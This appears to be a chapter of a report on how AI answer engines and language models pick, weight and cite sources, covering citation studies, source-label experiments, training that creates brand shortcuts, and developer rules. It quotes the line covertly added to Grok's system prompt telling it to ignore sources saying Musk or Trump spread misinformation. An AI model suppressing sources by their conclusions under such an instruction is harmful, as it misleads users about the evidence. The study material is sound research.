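To measure the model prior, Chen and Koudas switched off search and asked each model which brands and websites it would recommend for every question. ChatGPT's model included brands it knew in its searches and also favoured websites it knew. Websites in its prior ranked 1.38 times higher in the search results, and at equal rank they had 1.60 times the odds of being cited. Of ChatGPT's citations, 47% went to websites the model had named from memory. Some of that overlap is coincidence, since the websites it had named for a different question would have covered 25%.

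This is the closest the study comes to measuring the effect of a publisher's reputation. But it is an association, and the websites a model can recall are probably also larger and better on the subject than the ones it can't.

ChatGPT can mention a brand without support from any page it cites, as it did in 46% of its unprompted brand mentions. Among brands with equal support in the cited pages, those the model named from memory had 5.8 times the odds of a mention. Memory helped the small software vendors much less. ChatGPT's model named the tracked vendors from memory for only 2% to 16% of the questions, so they depended on what the search found. A cited third-party page that named a vendor multiplied the odds that the answer would name it by about 40, compared with about 4 for the internet providers. Marrowleaf is so obscure that it is closer to the small vendors in this respect.

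The researchers then tested the effect of names directly. They made 60 packets, each with a real question, five products described in profiles of equal length, and a short excerpt about each product from an outside publisher. They showed or hid the brand and publisher names and asked the models to rank the products. Since a model's ranking changes a little even when the prompt doesn't, they compared each change in ranking with the change between two runs of the same prompt.

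Showing brand names changed which products reached the top three 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did for ChatGPT's model, and 3.3 times as much for Gemini's. Given the same facts, ChatGPT's model placed the cable provider Spectrum in the top three 33 percentage points less often when its name was visible. Even when the prompt stated that the names were assigned at random and carried no information, the same profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

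Publisher names had a much smaller effect, 1.3 times that of repetition for ChatGPT's model and 1.6 times for Gemini's. Some publishers were well known and others obscure, so a strong preference for famous names should have produced a larger effect. But each excerpt was about a different product, so the publishers never contradicted one another. Laboratory tests that attach different source labels to conflicting claims are a better way to look for such a preference.

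### Does it help to come first?

In the test that rotated eight sources, ChatGPT's small model favoured whichever source came first. Part of the advantage of ranking first in ChatGPT's search could therefore come from the order of the text, regardless of the page's content.

The effect may be smaller for larger models. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave 130 everyday questions to the larger GPT-5.4, with a search tool that returned five pages at a time. The model cited 85.1% of the pages that were listed first when it first saw them, and 42.8% of those listed fifth. Better pages tend to rank higher, so position can't explain all of this 42-point gap. To isolate the effect of position, they took 113 pairs of pages, each pair returned by the same search and containing evidence for the same fact. They swapped the two pages and had the model write the answer again with everything else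 unchanged.

Putting a page above its rival raised its chance of a citation by 7.9 points, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In another 56 pairs, the average effect was exactly zero. Swapping two pages is usually a smaller change than moving one from first of eight to last, so the experiments don't quite contradict each other. Still, this evidence suggests that most of a top-ranked page's advantage comes from the page itself or from the reasons it ranked first.

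### Official, popular and independent sites

Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary Google results to use government and educational sites. Both also used less popular sites. The first source came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

Publishers' decisions explain some of this. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC and Reuters. All of them block Google-Extended, the name sites use in robots.txt to keep their content out of Gemini's training and answers. AI Overviews were also less likely to cite sites with this block, even though it doesn't apply to AI Overviews, and the researchers could not explain why. ChatGPT seems to cite some pages despite a block. Chen and Koudas found that 7.1% of the pages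 it cited disallowed OpenAI's search crawler, though they checked after collecting the answers, so some publishers may have added the block in the meantime.

Marketers call coverage by independent media and review sites "earned" media. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen and colleagues classified the sources for 300 consumer-electronics queries. Earned media made up 65% of Claude's citations and 57% of GPT-4o's, against 41% of Google's results. The difference came largely from forums and social media, which the two models cited far less than Google did. But when the query suggested that the user was ready to buy, brands' own sites made up 52% to 68% of every engine's citations. This fits with ChatGPT's heavy use of internet providers' own websites in the other study. Engines may prefer independent coverage when a person is comparing products, but they don't prefer it for every kind of query.

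### A few outlets get most of the news citations

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations from conversations between real users and twelve models in spring 2025. News outlets received 9% of them. Among OpenAI's news citations, 67.3% went to twenty outlets and 22.8% to Reuters alone. The top twenty received 31.9% of Google's news citations and 28.5% of Perplexity's.

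OpenAI's models also cited the largest share of outlets that professional raters consider high-quality, at 96.2%, compared with 92.2% for Google and 89.7% for Perplexity. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that weights authority heavily, since few outlets have the standing of Reuters. But Yang's data can't show whether the cause was the ranking, the model or a contract.

Licensing contracts and publishers' attempts to block AI companies seem to affect which sources are cited. *Revealed* (2026), by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, covered 100 news queries. The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, was a source in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The BBC, which has tried to keep AI companies away from its content, was in none of them, although it was in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews. IPPR describes the BBC as the country's most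 popular and trusted news outlet, and its absence from ChatGPT's answers is not evidence that it is unreliable. The sample is small, and Google produced an overview for only 61 of the queries. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports from the same research that, on average, a single news brand received 34% of each tool's citations to journalism.

Readers were never spread evenly across news outlets either, so the useful comparison is with what people read. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

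HHI = Σ *s*ᵢ²,

where *s*ᵢ is the percentage share of outlet *i*. Ten outlets with equal shares give 1,000, and a single outlet with the whole market gives 10,000. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, calculated the index from the think tank's figures and got higher values than for any way of reaching online news in Britain in 2017. He warned that the comparison isn't like for like, because the 2017 data mostly tracked real readers and the 2026 data came from test prompts.

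In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) compared citations with recent traffic to the same outlets across 76 countries. Citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five engines in their main dataset. In the median country, the ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini, with ChatGPT at 1.35 and AI Overviews at 1.57. They point out that some of this extra concentration is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources.

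More surprisingly, the engines agreed with each other more than traffic alone would explain. An engine's ranking of a country's outlets had a typical correlation of 0.51 with the ranking by traffic. If traffic were the only thing two engines had in common, their rankings should correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. The actual correlation was 0.65, so they share some other basis for choosing outlets. Similar training data could be one cause, but the study wasn't designed to identify the cause.

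Citations are less concentrated outside news. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found that the 25 most-cited domains received 28% to 32% of citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and 16% from Microsoft's Copilot. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, found that 3,863 of 21,033 domains received 80% of the citations in a Nordic and Baltic dataset, and that Wikipedia ranked first in 11 of 12 query languages.

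These counts treat all citations alike. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that 39.3% of the citations listed by engines that number them never appeared in the text of the answer. This figure does not measure whether the others support the sentences they are attached to.

### Asking the same question twice

One answer is a poor sample of what an engine cites. In the study by Chen and Koudas, two ChatGPT runs of the same question on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages. When Selvam and Ghosh had the model write its answer again from the same retrieved pages, 15% of its decisions to cite or not cite a page changed. AI Overviews are steadier, but less steady than ordinary search. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same queries twice at the same time, the Jaccard similarity of the sources was 0.66 for AI Overviews, 0.46 for Gemini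 and 0.78 for ordinary results. Small changes in wording, such as "what's" for "what is", also changed the sources in AI Overviews more than in ordinary search.

The consumer versions vary too. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over four days in July 2026, using 200 prompts that called for a list. Each prompt was sent fifty times to each engine from each of two countries. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Different sources explained only a small part of this, since answers that shared more sources were only slightly more alike. Eight runs almost always identified the item an engine most often put first if that item had a clear lead, but only about half the time if two items were close.

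These swings mostly average out over many answers, which is why the citation counts on odd and even days agreed so well. But the averages change over months. Chen and Koudas divided their 90 days into two-week windows and compared how citations were distributed among the pages of each website. Adjacent windows shared 40% of the variation for ChatGPT and 47% for Gemini, while windows ten weeks apart shared 14% and 29%. Kirsten and colleagues, again according to Martinez, found that AI Overviews kept 18% of their cited pages over two months, while ordinary Google results kept 45%. A publisher who checked once in June whether ChatGPT cited its marrowleaf page would have learned little about whether ChatGPT would cite it in September, even if nobody had edited any of the four pages.

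## Preferences for sources inside the language model

When retrieved pages disagree, the model must choose between them or report the disagreement. Both the text of each page and the name attached to it can affect that choice. Source preference is a model's tendency to choose information because of its named source when the content is equally good. It is hard to measure in a live engine because the health agency and the marrowleaf seller make different claims in different words. Researchers therefore create conflicts and vary only the named source.

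### Evidence without names

The first careful tests did not tell the model where a text came from. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web paragraphs that gave opposite answers to questions such as "is aspartame linked to cancer". They showed a model one paragraph for yes and one for no, in both orders, and counted how often its answer agreed with each. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a paragraph made little difference, or even made the model less likely to agree with it. Adding a short prefix stating that the text was about the question made the model considerably more likely to agree.

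Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and ignore much of what people look for in a credible text. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, received the pages without web addresses or publication dates, so the conclusion applies only to the wording of the evidence. In later studies that included publishers' names, the names mattered a good deal.

### Changing nothing but the source

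*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) uses invented facts and invented sources. The main difficulty with real ones was that models had already learned about them in training. The researchers started with fictional people, buildings, events and products, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters. This gave them 7,440 pairs of tables that contradicted each other on a single point, with both versions equally plausible. The sources were fictional newspapers, government agencies, private individuals and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

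A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, so the researchers could read off how likely it was to give answer A. They did this once without sources and once with them. Their measure of source preference is the difference:

SP = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named).

Suppose two tables about marrowleaf differ only in the daily dose, with 300 mg in table A and 500 mg in table B. Without sources, the model gives 300 mg a probability of 0.55. When table A is attributed to a health agency and table B to a social media user, the probability rises to 0.70, so SP is 0.15. With the tables in the opposite order, it rises from 0.47 to 0.59, so SP is 0.12. The average is 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points in favour of the agency. The subtraction removes any existing preference for 300 mg, and using both orders keeps a preference for the first table from being mistaken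 for a preference for its source.

The team tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. All 13 favoured a claim with a source over one marked "No source available", even if the source was only a username. Eleven favoured both kinds of institution (government agencies and newspapers) over both kinds of individual (private individuals and social media users). The combined ranking had government agencies first, newspapers second, and the two kinds of individual last. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An academic title helped only slightly in most models.

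The models had no good reason to choose either table, and "Can't be answered" would have been a sensible reply. When Schuster and colleagues offered it, most models gave it a probability below one half, and 11 of the 13 still produced the same ranking of sources. The test is also artificial because the models had to answer with a single letter or number, without reasoning first, and read tables instead of web pages. It shows that a source label alone can affect which of two otherwise equal claims a model chooses, but not how far a label would outweigh better evidence.

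### Repetition can outweigh the source

The same researchers then set one government agency against social media users who agreed with each other. They presented the agreement in three ways:

| What the model sees against the agency's table | Average shift from the original preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | All 13 models favour the users |
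| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Models still favour the agency |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | All 13 models favour the user |

Most of the effect comes from repeated text rather than from the number of people backing the claim. Two people back the claim in both the first and second rows, but the results differ. The third row, where the same user's table appears twice, has results similar to the first. The models favored the repeated table over the government agency even when that table had no source.

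An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. They kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, as a "teacher" and trained a second copy as its "student". The student learned to minimise

0.2 · *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 · *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

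where *D* measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are and is zero if they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains it to answer as if it had seen each table only once.

Training used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users, so the student model couldn't succeed by memorising types of source. When an unsourced claim competed with a government agency's, the training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repeating the unsourced claim by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency (21.5 of 29.6 points). When government agencies were compared with social media users, the repetition effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

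A developer can train a model to discount repetition while keeping its preference for some sources over others. Whether this would work on the open web is much less certain. The experiment used one small model and exact copies, which a program could have deleted. Five sites that each reword a seller's claim would be harder to detect, and sometimes five similar pages are independent reports.

### The right source for the subject

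A fixed ranking of source types can't account for expertise, since a medical journal is a good source on blood thinners but a poor one on computer vision. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this distinction in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. They gave 12 models from six providers pairs of articles with the same meaning but different sources, using real source names instead of invented ones as in the previous study. A source's score was the percentage of its pairs in which the model preferred its article.

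The models' preferences did vary by subject. They preferred the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but 19% of the time for computer vision. They preferred the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. There were odd exceptions. For example, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics. Preferences among news outlets varied less by subject, perhaps because most outlets cover everything.

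Models also don't always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the handle @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues point out that a model which relies on how a name looks may also mistake an impostor with a similar name for the real source.

A more realistic test used stories about 3,855 events from AllSides, a news aggregator that puts left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Each model chose one of three articles, first with the outlets hidden and then with them shown. Showing the outlets changed the choices substantially, and most models shifted further towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the outlets' names between articles changed the choices again. Models still often chose a right-leaning article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or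 centrist outlet.

If a model recommends fewer right-leaning articles, it may be responding to their arguments, their quality or the source names above them. Counting recommended articles to measure political bias can't, on its own, separate these causes. The names had only a weak effect on smaller models, which chose more evenly whether or not they saw them.

### Ratings that models give when asked

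A model's answers about which sources it considers credible are a poor guide to its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues compared stated preferences with behaviour for 15 contrasts between sources in each of 13 models. In 139 of the 195 comparisons, the stated preference pointed the same way as the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it pointed the opposite way. Khan and colleagues found similar gaps. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to larger followings when it chose between articles. Wan and colleagues had older models score paragraphs for persuasiveness, and the scores had little to do with which paragraphs changed the models' answers.

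The stated ratings still matter because some systems use them to score websites. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) summarises an audit by Yang and Menczer in which nine models rated news sites from the domain name alone. The models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.50 with human experts' ratings and 0.79 with one another. Agreement with the experts would explain a correlation of only about 0.25 between two models, so the models must share something else, as the engines did when they ranked news outlets. A second model's rating of a newspaper therefore only weakly confirms the first model's rating. The paper also cites evidence that models rate left-leaning sites as more credible.

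Larger models in the audit often declined to rate little-known sites for lack of information, while smaller models made more mistakes. Asking more detailed questions doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model's training data can't cover the reputation of a site that didn't exist yet. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) took its questions from the methods of professional fact-checkers. When Eldifrawi and colleagues adapted a similar approach to 300 outlets, it matched the experts' factuality labels 85% of the time, but most of its errors were on 30 new sites.

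Human ratings are also an imperfect benchmark. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared three models with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, two organisations that rate news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which examined models that read images as well as text, also used Media Bias/Fact Check, but describes its ratings as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Agreement with such a rater shows that a model has absorbed one professional standard, but not that the outlets it favours are accurate.

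### Agents that find their own sources

In all these experiments, researchers chose what the model would read. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead let 12 models run their own searches. The models handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. They wrote search queries, read up to ten results at a time (each with a title, an extract and a web address), and selected whichever ones appeared to meet the request.

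Because real search results differ in quality, the researchers paired results from different websites that met exactly the same user requirements. A separate model checked which requirements each result met, without being shown its source, and its judgements agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers also ran each list repeatedly in rotated order to compare the two results at the same position.

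Simply averaging a website's wins would still be unfair, because a site that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate competitors from match results, corrects for this. It gives each source *s* a rating β, chosen so that the ratings together best fit all the observed wins, losses and ties. For a match between sources *s* and *t*, the chances of the three outcomes are proportional to

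- only *s* selected: exp(β_s)
- only *t* selected: exp(β_t)
- both or neither selected: ν · exp((β_s + β_t)/2),

where ν reflects how common ties are. The preference score is the chance that the model selects only *s* minus the chance that it selects only *t*, when *t* is an average source with a rating of 0. If ν is 2 and a website has a rating of 0.5, the three quantities are 1.65, 1 and 2.57. Dividing each by their sum gives 32%, 19% and 49%, so the website's preference score is about 12 percentage points.

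All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others in every field, and they largely agreed on which. In the search for academic papers, arXiv, a free archive of research papers, scored 16 to 34 points above an average source. Reddit scored 21 to 38 points below, and its score was also negative for all 12 models in the other two fields. Sites of the same type sometimes scored differently. Ten models favoured Booking.com, while half of them avoided Expedia.

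To see whether these preferences could harm users, Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other. They counted only cases where the model selected exactly one of the two. The model selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured website and the better one came from an avoided website. It selected the worse result 19% of the time when both sources were neutral, and 2% of the time when the worse result came from the avoided website and the better one from the favoured website. These figures are medians across models and fields.

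The name alone doesn't account for the whole gap between 68% and 2%, since a Reddit thread about a hotel may mention every feature the user wanted and still be less useful than a page where the user can book a room. Two further tests isolated the effect of source names and web addresses. Hiding them weakened the preferences in every model tested. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured websites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided websites by 5.9. In most models, the web address alone produced over 80% of the change.

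The second test swapped the web addresses of two equally good results. The models chose the same text more often under the favoured address in all 36 combinations of model and field, and the difference was statistically significant in 33. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for academic papers. Since the text didn't change, this is strong evidence that models respond to the name itself.

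### How a source becomes a shortcut for quality

A model could pick up such a preference without anyone telling it which sources are good. Language models often learn from pairs of responses, much as ranking models learn from pairs of pages. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the response marked as better relative to the other. The training program doesn't record why a response was marked as better, so the model can learn to favour any feature that is more common in the better responses.

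Song and colleagues demonstrated this with three pairs of invented shops, including Kelto and Varnis. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products in which the better product always met one more requirement than the other. In one version, Kelto's name was on the better product 80% of the time, so a model could be right that often by always choosing Kelto, which takes less work than comparing the requirements.

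The models learned to use the shop's name as a sign of quality. After training, the researchers tested them on equally good products. If the shop's name had been on the better product 80% of the time in training, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, up from about 50% before training. If its name had been on the better product 20% of the time, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time, and with an even split they stayed near 50%.

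The same mechanism can remove a preference. The three models initially chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training in which Amazon had the better product in exactly half the pairs, they chose Amazon 50% to 52% of the time.

This shows that training can create source preferences, but not that it created the ones in commercial models, whose training data is mostly secret. Some evidence suggests that it did. Among the websites that appeared most often in the searches, those with better results on average also had higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences in two models built from the same base model, which points to the later stages of training. They also tested whether models simply favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic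 standards" in training text. The results did not fit this explanation, because Fox News often appeared near the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared near it less often but ranked high.

If this account is right, a model could come to prefer health agencies because answers based on their pages were better in many training examples. That preference would be sensible on average, but it would go wrong in cases like marrowleaf, where the agency's page is out of date and the useful warning is on a forum.

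### When prompts help

The two studies with real source names both tested whether a prompt can correct these preferences. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source, and the choices either hardly changed or moved further towards left-leaning and centrist outlets. Song and colleagues tried two prompts. The one that resembled Khan's also failed, but they report that the other reduced the preference.

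Their experiment used products whose price was missing from the search result. Models tended to rely on assumptions about the shop instead. One chose a shirt from Walmart over one from eBay partly because of "typical Walmart pricing", although neither result gave a price. Telling five models that the web address had no relation to the price changed the favoured shop's share by about one point at most. Telling them that the other shop usually had low prices reduced that share by 7 to 23 points.

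The studies agree that telling a model to ignore the source does little, perhaps because the model is left with no other basis for choosing, but that giving it a different basis can work. When Khan and colleagues had models choose between Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when asked to prioritise price, up from 48%. In Chen and Koudas's experiment, brand names still changed the rankings after the prompt had described them as random.

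The prompt that worked for Song and colleagues is hardly a general remedy, because someone has to know which source the model avoids, and the replacement belief may be false. Supplying the missing fact is safer. When the researchers added the same price to both products, the favoured shop's share fell by 3 to 28 points in all five models, though the preference did not disappear. For marrowleaf, the equivalent would be to give the model the pharmacist's explanation of the interaction instead of telling it that forums are trustworthy.

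### Why publisher names had little effect in the other test

These label effects look much stronger than the one Chen and Koudas measured with the models behind live engines, where showing publisher names changed product rankings only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as repeating the prompt did. Differences between models can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5.4 nano, which Chen and Koudas used as their "ChatGPT" model, was also one of the 12 agents that Song and colleagues tested. In that study, swapping web addresses changed its choices by 19 to 24 points.

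The tests differed in how much the source's name could affect the results. In the conflicts built by Schuster and colleagues, only the label distinguished two contradictory claims. In the product rankings, the publishers never contradicted one another, so even a strong preference for one publisher over another could have little effect on the order of the products.

The choice of names also differed. Song and colleagues swapped a website the model was known to favour with one it was known to avoid, the contrast most likely to show an effect. In their shopping test, the source was the shop selling the product, which makes it more like a brand than a reviewer. Brand names also had a strong effect in Chen and Koudas's experiment.

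The results may also be closer than they look, because the studies use different units. If repeating a prompt moves a product's chance of reaching the top three by 10 points, a ratio of 1.3 means that naming the publishers moves it by 13. Those 13 points include the model's ordinary variation, whereas the other two studies report an average shift towards a particular source. Converting one measure into the other would require more data.

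A publisher's name probably matters most when sources contradict each other and the text doesn't settle which is right. "Is marrowleaf safe to take every day?" is an example, because the agency says the evidence is too thin and the seller says yes. "Which marrowleaf brand is best?" is closer to the product rankings, so the name of the website that published a review should matter less. Putting contradictory excerpts about the same product into the packets used by Chen and Koudas would test this directly.

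## Rules on sources set by developers, customers, publishers and law

Training can lead models to favour Booking.com and avoid Expedia without anyone at an AI company deciding that they should. Other weightings start as a written decision by a developer, a customer, a publisher or a regulator. If these rules are published, outsiders can read them more easily than the numbers inside a model. The rules are also much faster to change than those numbers.

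### Instructions from developers

Developers usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's question in every conversation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 engineering post, describes a research feature in which a lead agent splits a question into parts and hands them to other agents, which each run their own web searches. People testing early versions noticed that the agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search, over "authoritative but less highly-ranked sources like academic PDFs or personal blogs". Anthropic added rules of thumb about source quality to the prompts and reports that this helped.

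The post gives no before-and-after figures, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. Still, the agents seem to have followed the search ranking until the prompt gave them a reason not to. That fits the experiments in which prompts worked when they supplied another basis for choosing. Anthropic also counts some personal blogs as authoritative, whereas the TrustRank team left sites that host personal pages out of its evaluation.

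In a system like this, an instruction about sources takes effect before the model starts to write. Each agent uses its assessment of one search's results to plan the next query. An agent that gave little weight to the seller's list of marrowleaf supplements could search again for "marrowleaf clinical trial" and find pages the first search missed.

Anthropic also had a language model grade the finished research, partly on whether the system had used primary sources over lower-quality secondary ones. Users never see this criterion, but if developers keep the prompts that score best, the way the grader applies it will affect which sources the product uses. Anthropic gives the content farms as an example of a problem that human testers catch and automated tests miss.

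The company published example prompts from the system, and in the one for the searching agents it warns about news aggregators, marketing language, speculation and unnamed sources. Because these are warning signs rather than a list of approved publishers, an agent can apply them to unfamiliar sites. The seller's list would do badly by these standards, and the pharmacist in the forum thread, known only by a username, might too.

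### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides the best-documented cases of a developer changing a rule about sources. In February 2025, users of the social network X found a new line in its system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". One user, whose post the Latin Times reproduced, said the line was in the part of the prompt that returns search results. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. Babuschkin said an employee had made it because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it, and that Musk was never involved. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

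Unlike Anthropic's rules, this line excluded sources based on their conclusions. It would exclude both a careful investigation and a baseless rumour if they made the forbidden claim, but keep a careless page that didn't make it. The marrowleaf equivalent, "ignore all sources that mention marrowleaf causes bleeding", would remove the forum thread now and the health agency's page as soon as the agency added a warning. The answer could then be misleading even if it cited only respectable publishers.

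For several hours in May 2025, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, this time one that dictated a response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to require that employees' changes be reviewed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* linked the episode to February's and to longer-running suspicions of political meddling.

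xAI's next changes also concerned sources, and the company did not blame them on a rogue employee. An update that spring told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI went further on 7 July, telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Users said that Grok's answers had moved to the right, and one pointed to an answer that cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. These accounts are weak evidence of the instruction's effect, because answers vary from run to run and the same update also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. A proper test would put the same questions to the same model many times, with and without the instruction about the media.

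The February episode is better evidence about who can change a weighting, because one employee did it alone. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that editing a system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly because it requires no new training. Outsiders caught the line because xAI let users read the prompt. Otherwise they would have had to infer the rule from Grok's answers. The reviews xAI promised in May should make it harder for an employee to act alone, but they would not prevent a change that management wants.

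### Lists set by customers and users

Businesses that build assistants on a commercial model can usually restrict which sites it searches. Anthropic's web search tool for developers accepts a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in the same request. OpenAI's tool also lets developers limit a search to chosen domains.

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an assistant that answers questions about supplements. If the chain allows only the health agency and a few medical journals, it excludes the seller's list, but also the newspaper's report on the trial and the forum thread. The model might then have nothing on marrowleaf except the agency's two sentences. An allowed list tends to miss good pages that nobody thought of. If the chain blocks the seller's domain instead, the other three pages stay, but the seller can return under a new domain the same afternoon, and a blocked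 list tends to miss bad pages that nobody has found yet.

Both kinds of list also treat a domain as one source, so a rule about Reddit applies equally to a thread that may contain a pharmacist's explanation and one that may contain a disguised advertisement. The pharmacy's customers probably can't see the list. If the assistant doesn't mention the trial, they can't tell whether the model read the newspaper's article and discounted it or never received it.

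Users can also control some of the weighting. In August 2025, Google introduced preferred sources in the United States and India. Users pick their favourite outlets, and Google shows them more often in Top Stories, the news box in its search results, when those outlets have published something recent and relevant. At launch, the feature changed Top Stories but not AI Overviews. Users may pick a small specialist site because they know it is excellent or simply because they enjoy reading it.

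### Publishers' permissions and licences

Publishers can withhold their pages from an engine, although they can't make it give those pages more weight. Withholding pages affects the engine's answers as well as the publisher's traffic, because the remaining pages then count for more. In the earlier example of a model that weights each marrowleaf page explicitly, the four pages together gave "yes, it is safe" a probability of 0.57. If the newspaper withdraws its page and the other three weights grow in proportion, the probability rises only to 0.59, but the answer loses its only report of a trial.

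The general danger is that reliable publishers have more reason to block crawlers than unreliable ones do. A newspaper that depends on readers' visits loses some of them when an engine summarises its reporting. The marrowleaf seller wants its text repeated as widely as possible, so it has no reason to block crawlers.

Publishers can also use permissions as a bargaining tool, since a company has little reason to pay for text it can take for free. Some publishers have signed licences with AI companies. A licence could increase a publisher's citations without any favouritism, for example by giving the engine paywalled articles that its crawler can't reach. It could also, in principle, include a promise of prominence. Outsiders seldom see the full contracts, so they usually can't tell whether a publisher has sold access or prominence.

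The gap that the Institute for Public Policy Research found between the Guardian and the BBC in ChatGPT's answers does not by itself show that licences matter, because the two outlets differ in whether they let OpenAI's search crawler in as well as in whether they have a licence. A better comparison for the Guardian would be an outlet of similar standing that lets the crawler in but has no licence.

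None of the citation studies described so far compared an outlet's citations before and after it signed a licence, so they don't show whether paying for content raises its citation rate. A study that did would also have to account for changes in the engine. Suppose a newspaper appears in 20% of answers before signing and 35% afterwards, while similar outlets without licences go from 18% to 28% over the same months. Those outlets gained 10 points, so the licence could account for only 5 of the newspaper's 15 extra points.

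### Companies that supply search results

An index of the whole web is expensive to build, so some answer engine developers buy search results from a company that already has one. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, it said it used third-party search providers as well as content from partner publishers. Developers who buy ranked results are relying on the supplier's judgement of which sites deserve to rank, whether or not they know how the supplier ranks them.

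An answer engine that buys search results can reorder them. Chen and Koudas found that hardly any of ChatGPT's source pages ranked near the top of Google or Bing, so ChatGPT seems either to reorder the results heavily or to rely on something else. However, a supplier may sell answer engines a different list from the one it shows the public.

Suppliers of search results can also withdraw them. In August 2025, Microsoft closed the service through which developers had bought plain Bing results and pointed them to another that feeds Bing results to AI agents. Courts and regulators have taken an interest in Google's index partly because developers depend on suppliers in this way.

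### The US judgment on Google's data

In December 2025, Judge Mehta made the remedies in the Google antitrust case binding. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give "qualified competitors" information about its index, data about its users' searches, and search results.

For each page in the index, Google must supply an identifier, the address, the times it first saw and last crawled the page, a spam score, a device-type label, and a way to recognise duplicates. Only the spam score resembles a judgement about quality. The list omits PageRank and the broader quality and popularity scores that came up in court. A rival would learn that the health agency's page exists and is not spam, but not how highly Google rates it.

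Google builds RankEmbed and a second statistical model, GLUE, from the user data. Google can withhold its algorithms and ranking signals, but a model that a rival trains on users' clicks could still learn any preference users have for familiar names, even if the rival never receives an authority score.

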